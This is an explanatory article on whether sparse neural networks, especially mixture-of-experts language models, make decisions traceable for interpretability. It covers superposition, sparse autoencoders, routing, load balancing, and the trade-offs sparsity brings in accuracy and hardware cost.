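# Sparse neural networks as a route to interpretability: tracing decisions through few active parameters, and what it costs

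## What sparsity means and why it might make a network traceable

In a sparse neural network, only a small part of the network contributes to any one prediction, either because most of it stays inactive or because most of its connections have a strength of zero. Engineers mostly want sparsity because inactive parts need little computation. Some researchers want it because, if only a few parts take part in a decision, a person might be able to find them, learn what each one does, and follow the decision from input to output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

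Part of the motive is safety. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that overseers now rely on reviewing an AI system's actions and the reasoning text it writes, and reports that several of the properties that make this work are weakening. A method that traced the computation itself would not depend on what the system writes.

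### How a language model computes a prediction

A language model takes in a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a paragraph, it adds one token to the text, runs again on the longer text, and repeats.

A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Parameters are set during training and then stay fixed. Most of them are weights, each of which gives the strength of one connection. Activations are computed afresh for each input. A neuron, the basic unit, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token.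 Because nobody chooses the individual weights, their purposes aren't known in advance.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from an opening bracket to the place where the closing one should go. The feed-forward part (also called the MLP) works on one position at a time, and most of what people call neurons sit there. With h for the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

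h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final residual stream equals the token's starting representation plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer have added. This helps researchers trace a prediction, because they can measure each part's direct contribution as a separate term. But the sum doesn't show how a later layer's contribution depends on what the earlier layers added.

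### Why dense models are hard to read

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in every prediction. That would matter less if each neuron had one clear function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Some real neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to just one concept.

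Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a vision neuron that fires for two types of animal faces and also for car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the same problem in language models with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires both that the neuron activate strongly on two concepts and that changing its activation change the model's behaviour on both. Under either definition, a researcher who sees that such a neuron was active for a prediction learns little about why the model made it.

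The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction. When only A is present, A reads 1, while B and C each read −0.5. A ReLU removes these false readings, called interference, because they are negative. When A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both features read about 0.5 instead of 1.

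The arrangement therefore works only if features seldom appear together. If A and B each appear independently in 1 input out of 100, they appear together and interfere in 1 out of 10,000. "Sparse" here describes how rare a feature is in the data, not how the network is built, and dense networks use this arrangement too. It makes the two neurons unreadable, because the first goes up for A and down for both B and C, while the second goes up for B and down for C.

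Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data with sparse features and found that the networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. By the same reasoning, rare features are the most likely to share dimensions, which is a problem for anyone trying to trace a rare behaviour.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, citing a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. If superposition is only one cause of polysemantic neurons, reducing it in a sparse network will remove only some of them.

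### Explaining a finished model afterwards

The most common response to polysemantic neurons is to leave the model unchanged and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its activations. The SAE converts the activations h at one location into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt h and the total size of the entries in z, and the second penalty keeps most entries at zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, which researchers or another language model label by looking at the texts on which it is active.

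SAEs have recovered millions of features from large models, many of them much cleaner than single neurons. They also have known failures, which Barez and colleagues list at length. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the dictionary may never or almost never activate. A feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization often share fewer than half their features, which makes it hard to say that any one feature is really in the model.

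Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that tracing a decision through an SAE's features hides complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so the trace may reflect the chosen features as well as the model's own mechanism. Each layer also needs its own SAE, which takes additional compute to train.

Researchers who use sparse networks build a model that should be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling a dense one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Gao and colleagues, suggests that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections instead of thousands, may be easier to understand.

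### Expert, activation and weight sparsity

People use the word "sparse" for quite different designs, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Expert sparsity is a property of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which replace a feed-forward layer with many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In a layer with eight experts, for example, only experts 2 and 7 might run for one token, and only experts 1 and 4 for the next. Inside an expert that runs, every neuron still connects to every entry of the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, define routing sparsity as the number of active experts divided by the number of experts in the layer, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. The ratio is 0.25 in this example and in Mixtral-8x7B, and about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

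With activation sparsity, most neurons in a layer output zero on any given input. A layer of eight neurons might produce 0, 0, 3.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0 for one token and a different pair of nonzero values for the next. All the connections remain in place. A neuron that outputs zero still computes the weighted sum of its whole input, but the sum is too low to produce a nonzero output.

Weight sparsity permanently removes connections, so the ones that remain are the same for every text. Suppose eight neurons could each take input from eight entries of the residual stream, which makes 64 possible connections. If training forces 58 of the weights to zero, a diagram of the connections would have six lines instead of 64. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Those models also have some activation sparsity, with about 1 activation in 4 nonzero.

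The terms conflict most directly for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which can correctly be called either sparse or dense. In ordinary usage they are the standard example of a sparse model, but Gao and colleagues call them "weight-dense" because almost none of their weights are zero.

For the same reason, a single parameter count can mislead. Total parameters are all the weights a model stores, active parameters are the weights it uses for one token, and nonzero parameters are the weights whose value is not zero. The first three rows of the table are models that Herbst and colleagues studied, and the last is an invented model with a sparsity of 1 in 1,000.

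| Model | Total | Active for one token | Nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 7 billion | 7 billion | almost all |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 7 billion | 1 billion | almost all |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 30 billion | 3 billion | almost all |
| Weight-sparse model (invented) | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |

### The argument for traceability

The hope that sparsity will let people trace decisions rests on four premises, which writers on the subject don't always keep apart:

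1. Few parts of the network are active for a given prediction.
2. The active parts have readable roles.
3. The links between those parts are few.
4. The resulting account is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model in fact performs.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a small weight-sparse model trained on Python code has to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit, the small set of units and connections that carries out this behaviour, has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to check by hand. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

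Sparsity does not by itself make a network traceable. Qwen3-30B-A3B is sparse because it uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token, but that is still 3 billion weights. A person inspecting one weight per second, without sleeping, would need 95 years to check the weights used for a single token.

Having few active neurons also doesn't guarantee that each one is readable. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 active neurons out of 1,000, and the meaning may lie in the combination, with no single neuron representing anything on its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that, in general, there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than the patterns they can form.

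Sparsity may still help. Herbst and colleagues reason that a router works as a filter. Each expert receives only a restricted set of tokens, so fewer features should compete for its neurons, which should reduce the need for superposition. This seems plausible, but an expert is often much smaller than a comparable dense layer, so crowding falls only if the router narrows the range of features by more than the expert shrinks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model which leaves most parameters out of each prediction might be able to have more nonzero weights before its computations start to overlap, but they did not test this.

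Tracing the connections between neurons is a separate problem from labeling them. If 100 neurons are active in one layer and 100 in the next, there are 10,000 possible connections, and in a weight-dense model practically all of them carry some signal. A researcher could have a perfect label for all 200 neurons and still not know which connections mattered. Weight sparsity sets most weights to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. It helps less with labeling. Gao and colleagues found that in harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models.

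No form of sparsity guarantees that an explanation is faithful to what the network computes. The list of experts that a token passed through records exactly which parts ran, but not what they computed or whether the output depended on it. A simple circuit can correctly describe one pathway but miss another that does the same job. Researchers usually check faithfulness by ablation, replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average and seeing what the model can no longer do. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, the models could still do the tasks; when they ablated the circuits and left the rest alone, performance collapsed. This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but they call the method an imperfect measure of faithfulness and say that full confidence would require a stricter test.

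## How a mixture-of-experts layer picks its active parameters

Most leading open models already run only some of their experts on each token, so researchers can look for interpretable parts in them without training anything new. The router selects which experts run, and how much researchers can learn from a list of those experts depends on what the router computes.

Mixtures of experts are decades older than the transformer. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained four or eight very simple experts to tell four vowels apart, along with a gating network that learned which expert should handle each recording. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used the design to save computation. Their layers had up to several thousand experts but ran only a handful for each word, and their largest model had 137 billion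 parameters. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the layer by sending each token to a single expert, and reached a trillion parameters. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten top-ranked models with a published architecture on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts.

### One token in one layer

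Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a typical case. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and each token passes through 8 experts per layer, or 384 of the 6,144 in total. *Function Over Form* (2026), which uses the same architecture at the same scale, reports that the residual stream has 2,048 entries per token and each expert has 768 neurons.

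Attention runs first, as in a dense model, and adds its output to the residual stream h. Rescaling the updated h gives x. The layer then works in five steps.

1. It scores the experts. The router is a single matrix W with one row per expert, and the scores are s = Wx. An expert's score is high when x points in a similar direction to that expert's row.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set T.
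3. It turns their scores into gate weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts in T. All other experts get a gate weight of zero.
4. It runs each selected expert, an ordinary feed-forward network with three weight matrices: Eᵢ(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x). SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The 768 products are the expert's neurons.
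5. It adds the weighted outputs to the residual stream: new h = h + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token gets the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 score highest, so only they run. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, their gate weights are 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27. The layer saves computation by skipping experts 3 and 4.

Models differ in whether they select experts before or after applying the softmax. Shazeer and colleagues selected first, as above. Fedus and colleagues applied the softmax to all the experts and then selected. In a top-2 version of the example, their order would give the selected experts weights of 0.61 and 0.22, and the other 0.17 would belong to experts that never ran. Some models then rescale the selected weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 again. A gate weight of 0.3 can therefore mean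 different things in two models.

Because the router is linear, tokens with similar x get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, confirmed this in five models and also found that tokens with very different x sometimes get similar scores. This happens because the router uses only part of x. As Ye and colleagues point out, anything in the residual stream outside the span of the router's rows has no effect on which experts are chosen, although the chosen experts still process it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 rows per router and 2,048 dimensions, so at least 1,920 dimensions don't affect the choice. Two tokens can therefore go to the same eight experts and set off quite different computations inside them.

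### Gate weight and contribution

An expert's contribution to the residual stream is its output multiplied by its gate weight, so the gate weight alone doesn't show how large the contribution is. Suppose that expert 1 in the example, with a gate weight of 0.73, outputs a vector of length 0.1, and expert 2, with a gate weight of 0.27, outputs one of length 2. Expert 1 then adds a vector of length 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.073 to the residual stream, and expert 2 adds one of length 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, more than seven times as long. A routing log records the selected experts and their gate weights but not the size of their outputs, so ranking these two experts from the log would put them in the wrong order.

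Herbst and colleagues wanted to find texts on which a given expert was highly active. A selected expert may output almost nothing, so they ranked texts by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the gate weight times the length of the expert's output. This is better than using selection alone, but it still measures only size. The outputs of two experts can partly cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers hardly use.

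It is less clear how often gate weight fails to match contribution in real models. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, give a reason to expect some agreement. Each time a token trains an expert, it shifts the expert's input weights and the matching row of the router along the same direction, x, so the two should come to respond to the same things. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through three models, including the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that higher router scores went with stronger signals into the selected expert's neurons. However, they standardised the numbers separately for each expert, so the result shows only that a given expert tends to respond more strongly to tokens for which its own score is high. It doesn't show whether, for a single token, the expert with the larger gate weight contributes more.

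Removing experts gives more direct evidence of their influence. In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with only the top two thirds of the experts the router selected, which for Qwen3-30B-A3B meant 6 instead of 8. The models kept 98.8% of their benchmark performance on average. So the experts with the lowest gate weights usually add little that a benchmark can detect, and gate weight is some guide to an expert's influence when averaged over many tokens.

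Some experts matter far more than others. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed just three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts, one each from layers 1, 2 and 3, and the average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 55.0. Removing randomly chosen experts instead left it at 70.4. The three experts stand out for their large outputs, which peak at 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert in the model exceeds 64. A routing log doesn't record output size, so it can't be used to identify them that way.

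Counting how often the router selects each expert doesn't solve the problem either. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compares five ways of choosing which 10% of the experts to delete from a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In one set of trials, deleting the least-selected experts gave the lowest average score, 43.2, compared with 44.3 to 45.0 for the other four methods and 46.8 for the intact model. This is weak evidence, because the gaps are small and selection frequency scored higher on some of the eight tests.

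The same distinction applies inside an expert. A neuron's contribution is the gate weight, times the neuron's activation, times the weights that carry it back to the residual stream. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored neurons by the size of this product over a sample of texts. When they used these scores to choose a quarter of the expert neurons to delete, six models retained 91% to 98% of their performance on average. So an expert that runs contains many neurons that matter little, and the log does not show which ones.

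### Load balancing

Without some correction, training tends to leave most of the experts unused. In the vowel experiments of Jacobs and colleagues, all but two or three experts ended every simulation with a weight of practically zero. Shazeer and colleagues explain that the imbalance reinforces itself: the experts that the gating network selects most often early on get more training and improve faster, so the network selects them even more often. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, give two reasons to prevent this: experts that the network rarely selects never learn enough to be useful, and when the experts run on different machines, the overloaded ones slow down the whole computation.

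The standard remedy is a penalty during training. In the form that Fedus and colleagues used, it is

penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave expert i, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With four experts and perfectly even traffic, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4 and the penalty equals α. If every token goes to expert 1 with certainty, it equals 4α. Training cannot adjust fᵢ directly, because it is a count and does not change smoothly, so the penalty works through Pᵢ and pushes hardest on the experts with the most traffic.

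Switch Transformers also had a fixed limit on how many tokens an expert could process in a batch. Tokens over the limit skipped the expert and continued along the residual stream unchanged. This typically affected fewer than 1% of tokens, but for those tokens a log of the router's choices would include an expert that never processed them.

A newer method replaces the penalty with a bias bᵢ for each expert. The layer selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, and training gradually raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. In the version that Ahrac and colleagues trained, the bias affects only the selection, and the gate weights still come from the original scores. The bias makes the log harder to interpret because an expert's selection depends partly on how much it was used during training, as well as on how well it matches the token. If expert 3 in the example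 had a bias of 0.6 and the others had none, its adjusted score would be 1.1, and it would run in place of expert 2, whose score is 1.0.

Balancing may also affect what experts learn, and therefore how easily they can be labelled. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that computing the penalty on small batches makes experts less coherent. A small batch covers only a few subjects, but the penalty pushes the router to spread its tokens over all the experts, so tokens on one subject scatter and each expert receives a mixture. Lasy et al. did not train models to test this theoretical argument. The Qwen team computes the penalty over the global batch, with the stated aim of encouraging specialisation.

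Ahrac and colleagues trained two models, each with about a billion parameters, that differed only in whether they used the penalty or biases. With the penalty, the rows of the router matrix became much more alike. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.57 and 0.63 in the layers they examined, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. They take this as a sign that the penalty erodes specialisation. That may be right, but the similarity figures aren't enough to show it, because a component shared by all the rows adds the same amount to every score, which changes neither the selection nor the softmax. Wang and colleagues prove that balancing pushes a simplified router towards letting whatever all tokens have in common add equally to every score. To show that specialisation suffers, one would have to look at which tokens each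 expert receives.

### Small experts and shared experts

Early models had a few large experts, while most recent ones have many small experts. Dai and colleagues describe the change as cutting each expert into m pieces and selecting m times as many, which leaves the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same. Selecting 2 of 16 experts allows 120 possible combinations. Cutting each expert into four means selecting 8 of 64, which allows more than 4.4 billion. Dai and colleagues hoped that smaller experts would have fewer unrelated things to learn and so could specialise more. The last two columns below are derived from the configurations of several open models listed by Chen and colleagues.

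| Model | Experts per layer | Selected | Routing sparsity | Possible selections in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.06 | 1.4 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 256 | 8 | 0.03 | 410 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 0.02 | 7 × 10³³ |

A smaller expert may be easier to describe in a sentence, but each token now uses more of them at once. Because the layer's output is their sum, a reader tracing a single step has to combine 8 or 16 descriptions. As with single neurons, the meaning may lie in the combination rather than in any one expert.

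Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router. Dai and colleagues introduced them to hold common knowledge, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. In effect, a shared expert is a small dense layer alongside the sparse one. It might make the routed experts more specialized, but the router's choices don't show what it contributes to each prediction. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with a scaled-down version of that design, reports that adding a shared expert slowed the model down without measurably improving its quality.

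### What routing leaves dense

The router selects only experts, so every token uses all the attention weights, as in a dense model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has three matrices of 2,048 × 768 weights, about 4.7 million in all. The 6,144 experts together hold 29 billion weights, or 95% of the 30.5 billion total that *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives for the model. The 384 experts that run for one token hold 1.8 billion, only about 55% of the 3.3 billion active parameters. The other 1.5 billion are the same for every token and are mostly attention weights and the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

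A chosen expert uses all 4.7 million of its weights. Its activation function, SiLU, outputs small negative values for negative inputs where ReLU would output zero, so hardly any neuron has an output of exactly zero. Each token uses about 295,000 expert neurons across the 48 layers.

The experts are also connected to one another only through the shared residual stream. Each layer adds its eight expert outputs to this stream, where they mix with each other and with everything earlier layers have added. An expert in layer 20 takes its input from that sum, and the routing log doesn't show which earlier experts supplied the part it responded to.

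Attention widens the search further because it brings in information from earlier tokens, each of which went through its own set of experts. Those experts can affect the next prediction in every layer except the last, where no attention step follows to pass their output on. In a text of 1,000 tokens, about 376,000 expert runs can feed into the prediction, and the log for the last token lists 384 of them.

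## What expert sparsity does to accuracy and computing cost

Developers build mixtures of experts because they get more accuracy for the same amount of computation, whether or not the experts are interpretable. If routing also makes a model easier to trace, developers could gain that benefit without losing accuracy. This depends on which dense model one compares the mixture with and which resources one counts.

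### Three comparisons with a dense model

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for a transformer is

C = 6 · Nₐ · D

where Nₐ is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Total parameters do not appear in the formula, so by this measure idle experts cost nothing.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion total parameters and 3.3 billion active ones. There are three fair ways to choose a dense model to compare it with:

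| Held equal | Dense model | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3.3 billion parameters, same training text | The mixture needs about nine times the memory |
| Total parameters | 30.5 billion parameters, same training text | The dense model needs about nine times the compute |
| Training compute | Any size, with the amount of text adjusted to match | Memory and amount of text |

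A mixture-of-experts model has the advantage over a dense model with the same number of active parameters, because it does as much computation per token and can store more. If the two models have the same total parameters and train on the same text, the dense model should do better, because it uses all its parameters on every token. If they have the same training compute, the mixture can train on more text because it uses less compute per token, and which model does better depends on whether memory is limited.

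### When only computation counts

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. In one series, they kept the number and size of the active experts fixed and varied the total from 2 to 256. At every compute budget they tried, the loss fell as the number of experts grew, and it was lowest at 256, where only 0.8% of the experts ran for each token.

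They summarise the advantage as "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the mixture needs. If A is the share of experts that run, their fitted formula comes to roughly

leverage = (A + 0.016)^(−p)

where p depends on the size of the experts and grows with the compute budget. For a design in which 3.1% of the experts run, they predicted a leverage of about 7 at 10²² FLOPs, which corresponds to a p of about 0.64. With the same p, even an unlimited supply of idle experts would only raise the leverage to about 14, so the gains from further sparsity shrink.

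To test the prediction, they trained a mixture with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the mixture averaged 45.5 on the benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense model. The mixture used about a seventh of the compute, but it needed nearly three times the memory because it had 17.5 billion parameters in total.

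In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) fixed the training compute and varied model size, sparsity and the number of training tokens. The sparser the model, the lower the loss it could reach. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute.

Developers of the largest open models have designed them accordingly. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Guo (2025) describes the experiments behind the design, in which every model ran eight routed experts and one shared expert per token, and only the total number of experts changed. According to the online summary *kimi K2*, running 1 expert in 8 took 1.69 times as much compute as running 1 in 48 to reach the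 same performance. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot reported that training the later Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. A sparser design was only one of several changes, so its share of that gain is unknown.

If compute is the only resource counted, ordinary expert sparsity improves accuracy without adding to it, so any gain in readability would require no sacrifice in either. Weight-sparse models, by contrast, need roughly 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense ones. Designs that alter the experts to make them readable can also reduce accuracy or require more compute.

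### When memory is limited

Memory limits how many experts a model can have, so Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixtures and dense models with the same total parameters and training compute. They trained nearly 200 models with 2 billion parameters and over 50 with 7 billion, and varied the share of active parameters from about 9% to 58%. The mixtures beat the dense models when about 20% of the parameters were active, and did worse when the share was higher or lower.

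The mixtures outperformed the dense models partly because they trained on more tokens. A model that uses a fifth of its parameters on each token can process about five times as many tokens for the same compute. When Li and colleagues also kept the amount of distinct text equal, by training the mixtures on the same text more than once, the mixtures still performed better. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise concludes that mixtures can outperform dense models under a memory limit.

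Abnar and colleagues also found a best level of sparsity for models of a fixed total size, but in their experiments it was higher for models that were larger relative to their compute budget. Li and colleagues, who found the same optimum at both of the sizes they tested, suspect that Abnar and colleagues trained their larger models too little. The disagreement is unresolved, because Li and colleagues tested only two sizes and Abnar and colleagues used short training runs. Abnar and colleagues' paper, *Parameters vs FLOPs*, is also inconsistent. According to one section, the best level of sparsity for a model of fixed size falls as the compute budget grows, but according to the discussion it rises. The first claim fits the rest of the paper's argument better, because a larger budget makes the same model smaller relative to that budget.

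The leading open models are much sparser than would be best if memory were the only constraint. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates about 11% of its parameters for each token, and Kimi K2 activates about 3%.

### Reasoning and memorisation

A lower loss improves some abilities more than others. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that mixture-of-experts models matched dense models of the same total size on tasks that depend on memorised facts, but did worse on reasoning.

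To find the point at which more sparsity starts to hurt, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained a family of models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 experts running for each token. More experts always lowered the pretraining loss. As the loss fell, scores rose on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose and then fell as the number of experts grew, even though the loss kept improving. Two programming benchmarks showed the same reversal. The reversal appeared only in models with many active parameters. In models with fewer active parameters, more sparsity helped on every task.

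They give two reasons for this. Reasoning seems to need computation on each token, since among models with the same training loss, those that ran more experts reasoned better. It also seems to need plenty of training data for each parameter. If each token goes to two experts and the tokens are spread evenly, each expert in a layer of eight receives about 31 billion of the 125 billion training tokens, while each expert in a layer of 256 receives about 1 billion. Reasoning scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens.

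Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning, and separately had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but neither removed the reversal, and models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. They tested only one benchmark and one kind of fine-tuning, so the results don't settle whether sparse models are harder to fine-tune in general.

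Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may also shift with more data. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per total parameter, which is near the peak in these much smaller models. Tian and colleagues trained their mixture on 57 tokens per total parameter. It scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, against 48.0 for the dense model, but it led by 6 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH and by 16 on the programming test HumanEval-Plus. These scores do not fit a general rule that sparse models reason badly.

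Abnar and colleagues found a related gap in reading comprehension, where sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same pretraining loss. They suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token. In their tests, writing out intermediate steps before answering helped mixture-of-experts models more than it helped dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

The decisions people most want to trace often involve reasoning. If the best model for reasoning tasks runs more experts on each token, a reader has more experts to examine at every step.

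### What idle experts cost on real hardware

An inactive expert still takes up memory, even though it does no computation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kimi K2 a total of 1.04 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 2,080 gigabytes, which requires 12 of Nvidia's B200 chips at 179 usable gigabytes each. A dense model with 32.6 billion parameters, the number Kimi K2 uses for each token, would fit on one.

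Spreading the experts over several chips also adds communication between chips. In every layer, each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. This exchange is called all-to-all communication because any chip may need to send data to any other. As the number of experts grows, the work also breaks up into many small matrix multiplications, which chips handle inefficiently. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* warns that when each expert receives too few tokens at a time, the reduction in FLOPs no longer saves time.

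Batches reduce the savings too. To use a chip efficiently, a service processes many users' tokens together, and different tokens need different experts. Suppose each token chose 8 of 128 experts at random. The expected share of experts that a batch of B tokens needs is

1 − (1 − 8/128)^B

With random routing, one token uses 6% of a layer's experts, 32 tokens together use 87%, and 100 tokens use 99.8%. Real routing is less random, so a batch would probably need somewhat fewer. The chip still computes only eight experts per token, but for 32 tokens it has to read most of the layer's weights from memory, and it uses each expert for only about two tokens. Li and colleagues identify this movement of weights as a typical bottleneck in running mixture-of-experts models. In very large batches, the chip uses each expert for many tokens, so it reads less per token.

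Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) considered training time as well as FLOPs when choosing sparsity in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They trained about 150 mixture-of-experts models at Amazon and fitted a formula for the loss, then built a second model to predict how fast each design would train on a particular cluster. The sparsest design was always best when they counted only FLOPs, as in the earlier studies. But on 512 chips, it took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one. Splitting the experts into smaller pieces increased the time per FLOP even more, by a factor of up to 2.66.

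When the hardware and the number of days were fixed instead of the FLOPs, the best design was no longer the sparsest. For most budgets, it left between 92% and 96% of the parameters inactive for any one token. In one case, with 256 chips and 20 days, the best design ran the chips at only about 12% of their peak speed. A denser design completed more FLOPs in the same time but reached a higher loss.

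The exact figures depend on the chips and software that Sarkar and colleagues used, and some of the predictions go far beyond their data. The 20-day case involves about 150 times the compute of the largest run they used to fit the loss formula. They also trained four of the suggested designs, and the speed ranking matched the prediction. A different design came first when they counted hardware time instead of FLOPs, although the top two were very close.

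Mixtures also take extra care to train. Shazeer and colleagues had to start training with the experts almost equally loaded, because an overloaded expert could exhaust a chip's memory before the balancing penalty took effect. Nakamura and colleagues add a penalty on large router scores to keep training numerically stable. Tian and colleagues found that mixtures need larger batches than dense models at high compute budgets, since each expert learns from only part of the batch.

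### Balancing load over larger batches

The balancing penalty can itself reduce accuracy, because it pushes tokens away from the experts best suited to them. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this loss to computing the penalty on small batches. In a large training run, each chip computes it on only a few sequences at a time, often all from one subject, so the penalty spreads that subject's tokens across all the experts.

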